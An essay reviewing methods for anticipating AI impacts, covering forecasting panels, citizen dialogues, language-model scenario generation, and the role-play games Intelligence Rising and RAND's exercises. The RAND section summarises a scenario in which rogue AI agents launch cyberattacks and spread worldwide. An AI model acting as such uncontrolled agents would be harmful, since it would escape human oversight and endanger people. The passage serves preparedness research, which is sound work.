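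Benchmark questions also resolve sooner than most others. A panel can underestimate test scores and still overestimate how quickly AI changes daily life, much as the biosecurity experts underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners. The panel's median expert predicted that driverless cars would provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who co-wrote the panel's report, predicted 2.2%, because companies have to build the cars and satisfy regulators city by city. The outcome will help show whether the experts underestimate AI in general or only its test scores.

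### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) gives the median expert's probabilities as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter said about 30% or less and another quarter said about 81% or more.

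A year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it largely on their own for 88 hours, and that OpenAI checked the result in Lean, a proof-checking language.

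Even so, the forecasts for 2027 will probably resolve as "No". For a "Yes", the panel's terms require the Clay Mathematics Institute to report that AI found a solution, or that people found one with substantial help from AI. In the second case, a majority of five specialists must also agree that AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland points out that the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises a solution only after it has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. A solution from autumn 2026 could therefore not qualify before late 2028. The process took seven years for the only problem solved before 2026, and a similar delay would also make the 2030 forecasts resolve as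 "No".

Under the two-year rule, a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025, within about four months of the survey, to count by the end of 2027. Mayland knew the rule, so he gave a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The median expert's 10% for 2027 suggests that many others overlooked the rule or expected an earlier announcement.

The terms could also give better scores to people who were wrong about AI. If the 2030 question resolves as "No" because recognition is delayed, a panellist who said 5% because she thought AI lacked the creativity for such problems would add 0.0025 to the sum behind her Brier score, while Mayland's 40% would add 0.16. The panel's written reasons help to identify such cases. Some panellists with low estimates cited the two-year rule, but others argued that AI of the current kind could not make the necessary conceptual breakthroughs,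 which events have shown to be wrong however the question resolves.

Different terms can also lead to different forecasts. Metaculus (2024) asked forecasters when an AI system working independently would settle a Millennium problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. This question has no two-year rule, but human work with AI assistance does not count. The 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035.

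A similar issue arose with a survey in which the panel's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models, but someone who wanted to know whether governments would intervene would probably consider it highly relevant.

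### Asking the same people again

In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question for the first time. Nine months earlier, it had asked panellists how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a scale from 5 to 10, where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Panellists spread their probabilities over the levels, and the institute calculated the average for those who had answered both times:

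| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The institute compared answers from the same people, so the rise can't be due to newcomers with different views, as it could be with two separate workshops. The gap between experts and superforecasters also halved in nine months, whereas four months of debate in the 2022 tournament had barely changed either side's views. New evidence about AI may have persuaded people more than argument did. But the institute publishes the panel's results, so superforecasters may have moved towards the experts after seeing their answers.

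Individual answers changed more than the averages did, in both directions. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Some of those who moved down may have had good reasons, and others may just have answered less carefully. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that repeated surveys may help separate real changes of mind from noise. One way would be to repeat a question after a few uneventful weeks and see how much the answers changed.

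A longer series can also show whether people react too slowly. If Ines expects next year's evidence to raise her estimate, she has reason to raise it now. A single increase may be a sensible response to a surprise, but if a panellist's estimates rise year after year, she has probably been giving too little weight to new evidence. In surveys of AI researchers, the predicted dates for human-level AI have consistently moved earlier, but the surveys did not follow a fixed panel, so they can't show how individuals changed their estimates.

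Following individuals over time requires the same wording each time, which makes a flawed question hard to correct. If the institute replaced the question about votes with one about probabilities, it could not tell how much of any change in the answers came from the new wording. It could measure the effect of the wording by giving the old version to a random half of the panel and the new version to the other half.

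## Scenario writing and dialogues with the public and affected groups

The monthly panel includes members of the public, but the institute decides what to ask them. Other organisers let people name the harms themselves. In 2023, residents of the European Union wrote short stories about how generative AI, which produces text, images and other media, might damage the news. In 2024, people in six countries spent up to six hours discussing either generative AI or facial processing, the use of AI to recognise or analyse faces. Neither exercise produced numerical probabilities, so Brier scores cannot be calculated for the participants.

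### Stories about AI and the news

For *Anticipating impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) recruited 156 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A third worked in information technology. Another third were current or former journalists, marketing writers or creative writers, whom the researchers called content creators. The rest took part as ordinary news consumers. In a trial run, too many answers came from low-wage countries, where the £11 fee was worth more, so the researchers set quotas for low-, middle- and high-wage countries.

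Participants read a briefing on what generative AI can do, where it fails and how fast it is spreading, then wrote a story at least 1,000 characters long. People in an earlier test had struggled to imagine people unlike themselves, so each group wrote about a main character in its own role. The researchers judged how creative, specific, believable and plausible the stories were, and paid the writers of the best tenth another £2. Afterwards, participants suggested ways to prevent the harms in their stories.

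The researchers discarded 20 off-topic stories, 12 of them by news consumers, and 17 that a language model might have written. They suspected a story if it showed at least two of four signs, such as a writing time under 20 minutes or a high score from a program that detects AI text. This left 119 stories: 35 by news consumers, 41 by content creators and 43 by technology developers.

The researchers compared the stories by labelling each passage with the harm it described. Two of them separately labelled 30 stories and merged their labels into one scheme. One researcher then labelled the other 89, adding labels when new harms appeared, and the whole team discussed the result. They identified 50 specific harms under ten themes. Nearly every story described a decline in the quality of journalism, and all three groups wrote about job losses, fake news and political polarisation.

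Other harms were mentioned by only one group. News consumers wrote about damage to mental health and about people giving up on the news. Content creators worried that readers would no longer be able to tell journalism from advertising, and technology developers worried that people would lose control of AI. The remedies people proposed also reflected their work, with developers favouring technical fixes and content creators stressing copyright protection.

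### Citizen dialogues in six countries

*Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags) summarises dialogues with 284 people in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia. *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on the 76 people who discussed generative AI in Nigeria, Japan and Germany.

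Local partners advertised the events through community groups. The organisers selected a mixture of genders, ages and levels of knowledge about AI from the people who registered, choosing at random among similar candidates. They paid participants, for example €50 in Germany. At least 54 of the 76 participants had a bachelor's degree, so the group was still unusually well educated.

Each table had four to seven participants and a trained facilitator, and worked through the same steps:

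1. After short talks about AI, participants used it to make a greeting card about their city.
2. They read summaries of mostly local news stories and chose to discuss education, public services, or arts and culture.
3. They considered a question such as "What if genAI systems were established in public service contexts?" They wrote its consequences in a ring around it, and the consequences of those in further rings.
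4. When ideas ran low, the facilitator handed out cards describing four kinds of risk from academic research.
5. Participants voted on which consequences to discuss, and rated how likely and how serious these were.
6. They described a desirable future and worked backwards to the measures that would lead to it.

In each country, one researcher coded the worksheets and the facilitators' notes, and a second reviewed the labels. The national teams then merged their labels, keeping any that appeared in only one country.

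All 14 tables included generative AI in their desirable future, and ten of them discussed education. Participants everywhere wanted the technology to be accessible, but in Nigeria they talked about the cost of the tools and poor internet connections, and in Japan about inequality between people with and without digital skills. Participants at all five Nigerian tables wanted to encourage people to use generative AI for learning or work, which no table in Japan or Germany listed as a requirement. Privacy came up at three of the five German tables, one Nigerian table and no Japanese tables.

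Participants in the dialogues on facial processing expected it to improve public safety and convenience, but also feared misidentification, a loss of anonymity and changes in how people behave when watched. Ullstein and colleagues report that participants in India and Germany were more critical than those in Bolivia, Nigeria and Japan.

Each exercise raised a harm that the other missed. Participants at the tables discussing generative AI never explicitly mentioned disinformation, a central theme of the news stories. Participants at two tables raised harm to the environment, which appeared in none of the 119 stories even though experts often list it. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions had directed people's attention to the media. A harm can be missing from a list because participants don't know about it or because the instructions directed their attention to other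 topics.

### Two arguments for including non-experts

One argument for involving non-experts is that they know about harms that experts miss. A teacher may know how pupils would misuse a learning assistant, and a freelance illustrator knows which commissions would disappear first. Researchers can test this claim by comparing the harms that experts and non-experts list.

The other argument is that people have a right to a say in risks they bear. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analyses the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In 39% of the incidents, AI harmed people who had not chosen to use it, during ordinary activities they could not avoid, such as walking down the street or crossing a border. Their claim to be heard does not depend on whether they can add to the experts' list.

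This right does not include deciding how large a risk is. If residents refuse to live with a 1% chance of an accident, a government may be obliged to respect that, but their refusal does not change the probability. Organisers of a session based on this argument should therefore ask people which risks they would accept, for what benefits and on what conditions. The citizen dialogues came closer to this than the story-writing exercise, because their participants weighed benefits against risks and set requirements.

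The two arguments also call for different participants. Organisers who want to find an overlooked harm need only one person who notices it, so they should look for people with unusual experience, whereas those who want to give people a say need a group that can speak for those affected. Hohendanner and colleagues do not claim that their volunteers were representative, and Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were mostly white and well educated. The Collective Intelligence Project favours breadth, and its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on seven rounds of questions to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries.

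A say also requires some power over the result. In their review of 59 papers, Barnett and colleagues distinguish four levels of participation:

| Level | What participants do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rate or comment on what the researchers present | 21 |
| Include | Alter the researchers' scenarios or options | 13 |
| Collaborate | Help to create them, with less authority than the researchers | 17 |
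| Own | Design the process and decide the outcome | 5 |

The other three papers involved no participants. In 19 of the 21 papers at the lowest level, experts alone wrote the scenarios. That may be enough to learn what people think of a danger the researchers already know about, but it is a poor way to find new dangers. Participants at the highest level control the exercise, but that doesn't mean anyone outside it will act on their conclusions.

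### Do non-experts find harms that experts miss?

The clearest evidence that the public can identify harms experts miss comes from complaints about harms that have already happened. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) compares harms that people described on Reddit with lists drawn up by experts. Some users grieved when a company discontinued their AI companion, a harm with no direct equivalent in any of the expert lists reviewed. But over 70% of the posts concerned harm to the writer, and few mentioned environmental damage or the concentration of power. Individuals can rarely trace such large-scale harms to a particular product. The users were also reporting their experience, so the comparison does not show that they could have foreseen the harm.

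Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, tested foresight more directly by asking 42 experts and 42 laypeople to map the consequences of four AI products, using rings like those in the citizen dialogues. The products ranged from chatbot companions, which are already common, to an app for arranging one's own death, which is only a concept. The laypeople raised more emotional concerns. Both groups named mostly direct harms and few "systemic" ones, which spread through society. However, other experts rated the risks, and experts may undervalue harms that their profession overlooks.

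Experts have blind spots. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the incident database with the MIT AI Risk Repository and with the risks developers describe in their model documentation. Malicious use accounted for 22% of the harms in the incident database, 17% of the risks in the MIT repository and 4% of the risks developers described. These shares measure emphasis, not coverage, since a list that mentions malicious use once has still covered it. The comparison included no laypeople, so it can't show whether they would have filled the gaps.

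No study seems to have checked laypeople's scenarios or dialogue worksheets against later incidents. The stories from 2023 are now old enough for such a test. Researchers could compare them with an expert list from the same year by counting how many kinds of later incident each anticipated. They would have to label incidents and predictions in the same way. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) does this for incidents only, sorting those in schools and workplaces by type of harm and allowing several labels for each.

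The result would depend on how precise the labels were. "Misinformation" matches many incidents, while "grief after a company shuts down a companion" matches only a few. A long list of vague harms would therefore score well without helping anyone prevent them. Researchers could reduce this problem by fixing the level of detail in advance, comparing lists of equal length, and having people judge the matches without knowing who wrote each list. Harms that attract no publicity are also less likely to enter an incident database, so a layperson might correctly predict a harm that nobody ever reports.

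### Agreement between coders and stability between groups

Researchers can check whether two people find the same harms in the same text even without knowing what happened later. Raw agreement is a misleading measure of this when a harm is rare. Suppose two coders look for mentions of hacking in 100 stories, and each marks five, with no overlap. They agree about the 90 stories that neither marked, so their raw agreement is 90% even though they never marked the same story.

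Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. If two coders each mark 5% of the stories at random, they will agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of them. The kappa in the example is therefore slightly below zero. By comparison, two members of Barnett's team reached a kappa of 0.94 when deciding which papers to include in their review.

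Neither Kieslich and colleagues nor Hohendanner and colleagues report such a figure. In both teams, coders settled disagreements by discussion, which is common in qualitative research and can improve the labels. But readers can't tell whether a different team would have produced the same list. In the dialogue study, the second coders saw the first coders' labels, which may have influenced their own.

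A high kappa would show only that the coders read the texts the same way. Another group of participants might still have written about other harms. Of the 50 harms in the news stories, only nine appeared in all three groups, and about 20 in just one. Kieslich and colleagues take such differences as support for recruiting people with varied backgrounds, but chance could have produced many of the differences.

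Suppose 5% of the people in every group would mention a certain harm. The chance that none of the 35 news consumers mentions it is 0.95³⁵, or 17%. For the 41 content creators and 43 developers, the chances are 12% and 11%. So about one time in three, at least one group will seem unaware of the harm even though the groups don't differ. Researchers could estimate the effect of luck by splitting each group at random and checking how much the halves differ.

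A harm's absence from a group's stories doesn't show that the group was unaware of it. The researchers' table lists copyright problems as a harm only in the news consumers' stories, yet content creators were the group that most often asked for copyright protection afterwards. They evidently knew about the problem but had written about something else. Security may not have been only the technology developers' concern. The paper's text attributes it to them, but the table also lists cybersecurity under news consumers, and a news consumer wrote the quoted story about a hacked radio station.

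### How organisers and news influence the answers

The briefing for the news stories listed inaccuracy, missing sources and bias as weaknesses of generative AI. All three later appeared among the harms, and inaccuracy was one of the most common. Participants might have thought of them anyway, but the results can't show how many would have. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a survey better suited to measuring this. Some participants, chosen at random, read only about a use of AI and said what could go wrong, while others read about a use and a failure. Organisers could test a briefing the same way, by withholding it from a random half of the participants.

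In the citizen dialogues, participants saw the risk cards only after writing down their own ideas. This order is sensible, and it would be more useful if facilitators marked which notes came before the cards. The rest of the programme may have encouraged a favourable view of AI. Participants had volunteered for an event about AI, began by using it to make a greeting card, and then discussed a question that assumed its adoption. Hohendanner and colleagues find it noteworthy that every table kept generative AI in its desirable future, since the process allowed them to reject it. Given these conditions, this is weak evidence that the wider public would do the same.

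News coverage affects both kinds of exercise. Some participants in Poland linked AI to disinformation about Russia's war in Ukraine. Hohendanner and colleagues suggest that all five Nigerian tables may have chosen education because the Nigerian media focus on it when they report on generative AI. The organisers also selected the articles that participants read. Recent news can alert people to real dangers, but it makes agreement between groups less informative, because three groups that all name fake news may have read the same headlines rather than noticed the problem independently.

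Unlike people writing alone, people in a group discussion can be swayed by a confident speaker. The dialogue organisers set rules for fair discussion, and facilitators watched how long each person spoke. Neither the facilitators nor the participants reported that anyone had dominated. Participants also rated how well the group's results reflected their own views, and the average ratings were between 4.0 and 4.3 out of 5. These ratings suggest that participants were satisfied, but someone whom a confident speaker had won over would also give a high rating. Participants could first write down their ideas in private, as in the IDEA protocol, so that organisers could see which ones disappeared during the discussion.

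Organisers can also change the meaning of participants' views when they summarise them. Among the tables discussing generative AI, only participants at German tables asked for rules on consent. In the researchers' joint recommendations for all countries, this became a demand that developers train models only on data whose owners have given explicit consent, "without exceptions". The researchers combined the recommendations because participants' views overlapped a great deal across countries and the largest AI companies operate worldwide. They also list some national differences separately, but a policymaker who reads only the main recommendations would think that participants in all three countries had made this demand.

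This risk is common in scenario research. In 19 of the 59 papers in Barnett and colleagues' review, the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves from what they had observed in a community. A professional writer may produce a clearer story than the participants would, but may also leave out the detail that made their concern unusual. Participants could catch such omissions if organisers showed them the summary before publishing it.

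### Scenarios written by language models

Language models can produce far more scenarios than a workshop can, and two of the papers in the review used them for this. In one, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos generated many scenarios to explore how a rule in the EU's AI Act might change the outcome. They later gave these scenarios to laypeople to help them start proposing policies. A model can rewrite a story with a single condition changed, which is difficult for a human writer to do hundreds of times.

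Other researchers use language models to make the search for harms more systematic. In *ECHO* (2025), a model lists the people affected by AI in a given field, and the method then pairs each of them with each type of AI bias to create a short scenario. People and language models choose the likely harms from a fixed list. The pairing makes it harder to overlook a group, but nobody can report a harm that isn't on the list. *RiskLens* (2026) describes tools for product designers, including AHA!, which generates examples of harm to different people, and Farsight, which finds reports of past incidents relevant to a planned product. Past incidents provide realistic examples but are little help in anticipating harms that have no precedent.

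Fröhling and colleagues also had simulated participants map the consequences of their four products. They ran the exercise 30 times for each product and extracted 103 systemic risks. But for one product, only 24% of the risks named by human participants were systemic. Part of this difference may arise because the researchers had filtered the models' output for systemic risks. Seven leading specialists reviewed 85 of the simulated risks and added 19 that were not on the models' list. The researchers recommend using models to broaden the search and people to judge the results.

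A language model can usefully add to a panel if the aim is to find more possible harms, and researchers can test its list in the same way as any other. The argument from rights does not support replacing people with models, because a simulated resident does not bear the risk and cannot accept or refuse it on behalf of someone who does.

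## Role-playing exercises about the development of advanced AI

In a role-playing exercise, each player decides for only one side and has to deal with whatever the others do, whereas the writer of a scenario decides what everyone does. A thousand survey respondents could predict how China would respond to new American limits on chip exports, but none of them would have to act again after seeing China's response. Surveys also record what people think rather than why, as Avin (2024) points out in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, and every estimate could be wrong in the same way. In his review of methods for exploring the future of AI, Avin favoured role-play, and the review led to Intelligence Rising, the game in which teams compete to develop advanced AI.

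### How a game works

Most games of Intelligence Rising have 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams play governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version in which each team had two characters, such as a president and a defence minister, or a chief executive and the head of an AI laboratory.

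Each turn represents about two years:

1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything from a treaty to a blockade, and divides its AI research capacity between projects.
3. All teams commit to their choices without seeing the others' choices. They may keep their actions or their research secret.
4. The facilitator decides what happens, partly with dice, and describes how the world has changed. Only the teams involved learn the results of secret actions.

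Each team has scores for its budget and its military, cyber and "soft" power (its influence over others). Research follows a diagram in which earlier discoveries unlock later ones. The last level is radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

Because players can attempt anything, the facilitator's judgement matters a lot. If the American president tries to nationalise Microsoft, the facilitator has to decide how strongly Congress and the courts resist. When a team is ready to deploy radically transformative AI, the facilitator usually asks whether it wants to delay for safety reasons, and a dice roll then helps determine whether the system is safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators handled such decisions differently.

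In the debrief that Avin and colleagues describe, the facilitator reveals everything that was hidden. Players discuss what surprised them, how well they pursued their roles' aims, and which of the facilitator's decisions they disagree with. The facilitator also tells them that the game assumes fast technical progress.

### What the facilitators report

When research is public, the companies almost always start to race. They spend much of the game telling governments how important safety is, but put most of their research capacity into making AI more capable. They then hurry to add safety measures at the end. In quite a few games, the side falling behind attacks the leader before the leader's system can be deployed.

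Few games produce an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When one does, the facilitator asks each team in secret whether it will comply, and usually at least one does not. But nearly all the good endings involved coordination, and pausing before the most advanced level often prevented a catastrophe.

No team chose to delay deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew about the dangers. If 40 teams in separate games had the choice and all refused, the true rate of delay among similar players under these rules is probably below about 7%. The result is much weaker evidence about real companies, whose directors can go to prison or lose their savings.

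Players' ideas about their roles also affect the results. Teams playing China tended to take safety at least as seriously as teams playing the United States. But most players came from Europe and North America, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that a confident portrayal of a role isn't necessarily accurate. This finding is therefore better evidence of how Western players imagine China's government than of how that government would behave.

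### Findings that follow from the rules

The game's design partly determined some patterns. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments unless the governments acted early, and they report that companies outpaced governments in most games. The table separates the rules behind five such patterns from the players' choices.

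| Pattern | Relevant rule | What players decided |
|---|---|---|
| Governments fall behind | New AI products create problems that lower global stability | Which problems to tackle |
| Teams build up cyber power | Cyber power is one way to win | Whether to steal research or sabotage it |
| The US rarely nationalises companies | Attempts face extra checks | Whether to try |
| Elections disrupt US strategy | An election takes place every two turns | How a new president behaves |
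| China's government and company act as one | They are separate teams, with no instruction to cooperate | To sit together and plan jointly |

The players influenced the last pattern more than they influenced the others, though they may have been acting out a common belief about China. The first pattern came mostly from the designers, but players also contributed to it, since some government teams were still working on misinformation when companies were close to radically transformative AI.

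Racing is also dangerous in the game partly because of how the rules combine risks. If several teams deploy radically transformative AI on the final turn, each rolls separately for safety, and a single failure prevents a good ending. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe (an invented figure), the chance of a good ending is 70% with one team and 34% with three, however well they play. The real risk might follow the same pattern, but playing the game can't confirm this because the pattern is built into the rules.

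A known ending may also encourage betrayal. A team that breaks a treaty on the final turn faces no consequences later in the game, whereas governments and companies usually have to keep dealing with one another. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the project validates growing alarm about runaway competition. The project gives reasons to take that alarm seriously, but validating it would require evidence from outside the game.

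The record of the games is also incomplete, since facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43. The published findings rest largely on the memories of three people who helped design the game, ran the sessions and co-wrote the paper. A fourth author, who had not facilitated, had each of them list observations separately before discussing them. This reduced their influence on one another at that stage, but they had already been sharing lessons from the games for years.

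### A RAND exercise with a published method

RAND, the research organisation that developed the Delphi method, has published more detail about its own exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which players advise the American president as members of the National Security Council. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits robots, vehicles and water systems and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators find that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

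Notetakers recorded the discussions, and analysts compared the notes from the four runs. The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI system, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. Because it would be difficult to do both, they asked for a faster way to identify attackers and looked for measures that would help in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

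The designers hid the attacker's identity, so players were likely to ask for better ways to discover it. The conflict between the possible responses is more informative, because the players had to work it out themselves. However, all the players were on the American side and the second turn was scripted, so no one could act for China by refusing to help or taking advantage of the confusion. The exercise is therefore much better evidence of how advisers reason together than of how rival governments respond to each other.

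The published list of participants also helps readers judge the results. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those 17 took part in the same run. In another run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts. A difference in results between these two runs could be due to who was playing.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which players learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within a year. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. The decision to race depended partly on beliefs about what the winner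 would gain. In Intelligence Rising, the conditions for victory partly determine this in advance.

RAND has continued the series. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs, with 119 participants, of an exercise about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Co-author Rich Girven says the exercises aim for preparedness rather than prediction. By that standard, a run succeeds if it uncovers a missing plan or capability.

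### What an outsider would need to see

To tell the players' contribution from the designers', an outsider would need:

- the rules, starting scores, victory conditions and briefing for each game
- every action in order, including secret ones, with the players' reasons written down before they knew the result
- each decision by the facilitator, with the odds, the dice roll and the reason
- who played each role, and what they believed about AI beforehand
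- the same information for every game, including those that nobody found memorable

The first item matters because the rules have changed. *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, lists five versions of the exercise for different audiences.

With such a record, an outsider could see whether a company's team raced because it feared a rival, because it wanted to win the game, or because the facilitator had ruled that slowing down would fail. But even a complete record of games played under one set of rules can't show what the same people would have done under another. To find that out, organisers would have to change one rule at a time and randomly assign groups to the versions. For example, they could hide which turn is the last, or reward teams only if the world survives. Facilitators who had not designed the game could run both versions.

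Intelligence Rising's designers may already have data that could help explain why government teams fell behind in earlier games. In 2023 they added a "policy tree", which reflects published research on how to govern advanced AI, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded the games that used it from their analysis. If governments kept up better in those games, the earlier teams may have fallen behind partly because they had to invent policies on the spot. The comparison would be imperfect, since players also knew more about AI by then. RAND's designers also changed their scenario slightly between runs, but they did so to sharpen the discussion, not to measure the effect of the changes.

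### Role-play as a forecasting method

Role-play has done well in forecasting tests on much narrower questions. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, took real conflicts, disguised the names and asked people to predict the decision that ended each one. One was a 1975 dispute over a dam on the Euphrates that brought Iraq and Syria close to war. Some students acted out the parties and negotiated until they reached a decision. Other students, and experts in game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices), read similar descriptions and chose the most likely outcome from a list.

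*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six conflicts. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) kept five of them and added three.

| Share of correct forecasts | Six conflicts (2002) | Eight conflicts (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Students in role-play | 64% | 62% |
| Game theorists | 37% | 31% |
| Students using unaided judgement | 28% | 31% |

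In the later study, picking at random would have been right 28% of the time. Role-play was the most accurate method in all eight conflicts, although its accuracy ranged from 29% for a protest by Dutch artists to 90% for the Euphrates dispute. Combining the separate groups' results gave the right answer in seven of the eight. The 77 academics, students and practitioners Green asked beforehand had not expected role-play to do best. Their median guesses were 40% accuracy for role-play and 50% for game theorists.

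Critics of the first study, including the economists Ido Erev and Alvin Roth, suggested that some kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better. Green therefore chose the three new conflicts from types that game theorists had studied. The game theorists improved to 39% on those three, but the role-players got 63%. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, J. Scott Armstrong (2002) argues that the original design favoured game theory, so role-play's real advantage was probably larger. However, he was not a neutral judge, because he worked with Green and had supplied three of the conflicts.

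The study also covered only eight conflicts, which is a small sample however many students acted them out. The game theorists were unpaid volunteers who spent less than 40 minutes on most of their forecasts, although those who spent longer did no better. Green knew how the conflicts had ended, so his descriptions could have contained unintended hints. Such hints can't easily explain the gap between the methods, because the game theorists could have noticed them too.

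The gain in accuracy seems to come from interacting, not just from imagining oneself in a role. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked people to think through how each party would see the situation, and found no improvement. The participants included 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, whom the researchers counted as experts. When groups of novices acted out the same nine conflicts, 60% of their decisions matched the real ones. Experts can also forecast better without role-play by systematically comparing a conflict with similar past ones. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, this method beat chance but not role-play.

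These figures don't apply to Intelligence Rising. Green's players had to reach one decision in an existing conflict and chose among a few possible outcomes. An AI game covers a decade or more and includes technology that nobody has seen, and each of the facilitator's decisions affects everything that follows. A fairer use of Green's results would be to have ten or more groups role-play a single upcoming decision, such as whether two governments will sign a particular agreement on AI, and then score the result.

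### Why a vivid story seems likely

Players also finish a game with a detailed story they helped create. Each added detail makes a story less probable, as in the chains of estimates for cyberattacks, but people often judge more detailed stories to be more probable.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy.

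One objection is that readers may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still judged the more detailed description more probable.

Professional forecasters made the same kind of error. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric means of their estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the story more convincing and more than tripled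 the estimate. The objection about Linda hardly applies to this study, since nobody saw both versions.

Just imagining an event can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. Each group then thought the victory it had imagined was more likely (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982), Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found that imagining an event can also affect behaviour. Of householders who had imagined themselves enjoying cable television, 47% later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who had only heard about its benefits.

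The effect depends on how easy the event is to picture. In a 1985 experiment, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Students who imagined having familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who tried to imagine vague ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it.

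Players of Intelligence Rising do much more than imagine an event for a few minutes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the game can greatly alter players' beliefs and makes radical change from AI seem possible. They also say that running it has made them considerably more worried about a race and about military conflict. They had watched dozens of such conflicts, but in a game whose rules they had written.

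Players who change their beliefs after a game may be right to do so. The designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, so that players would consider rapid progress. The game's pace turned out to be closer to reality than the designers' own forecasts, and players who took it seriously were better prepared. But a game in which AI stalled for ten years might have been equally persuasive.

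Researchers have found ways to reduce such errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In that group, 65% gave the narrower category the higher figure. When the researchers asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each category, only 25% made this mistake. In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that people's judgements became less one-sided after they explained how a different, plausible outcome might happen.

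In the debrief, facilitators could ask players to imagine 100 worlds that start like the present one, and to estimate in how many a race would begin and how many of those races would lead to war. They could also show players how other groups' games ended after starting from the same point.

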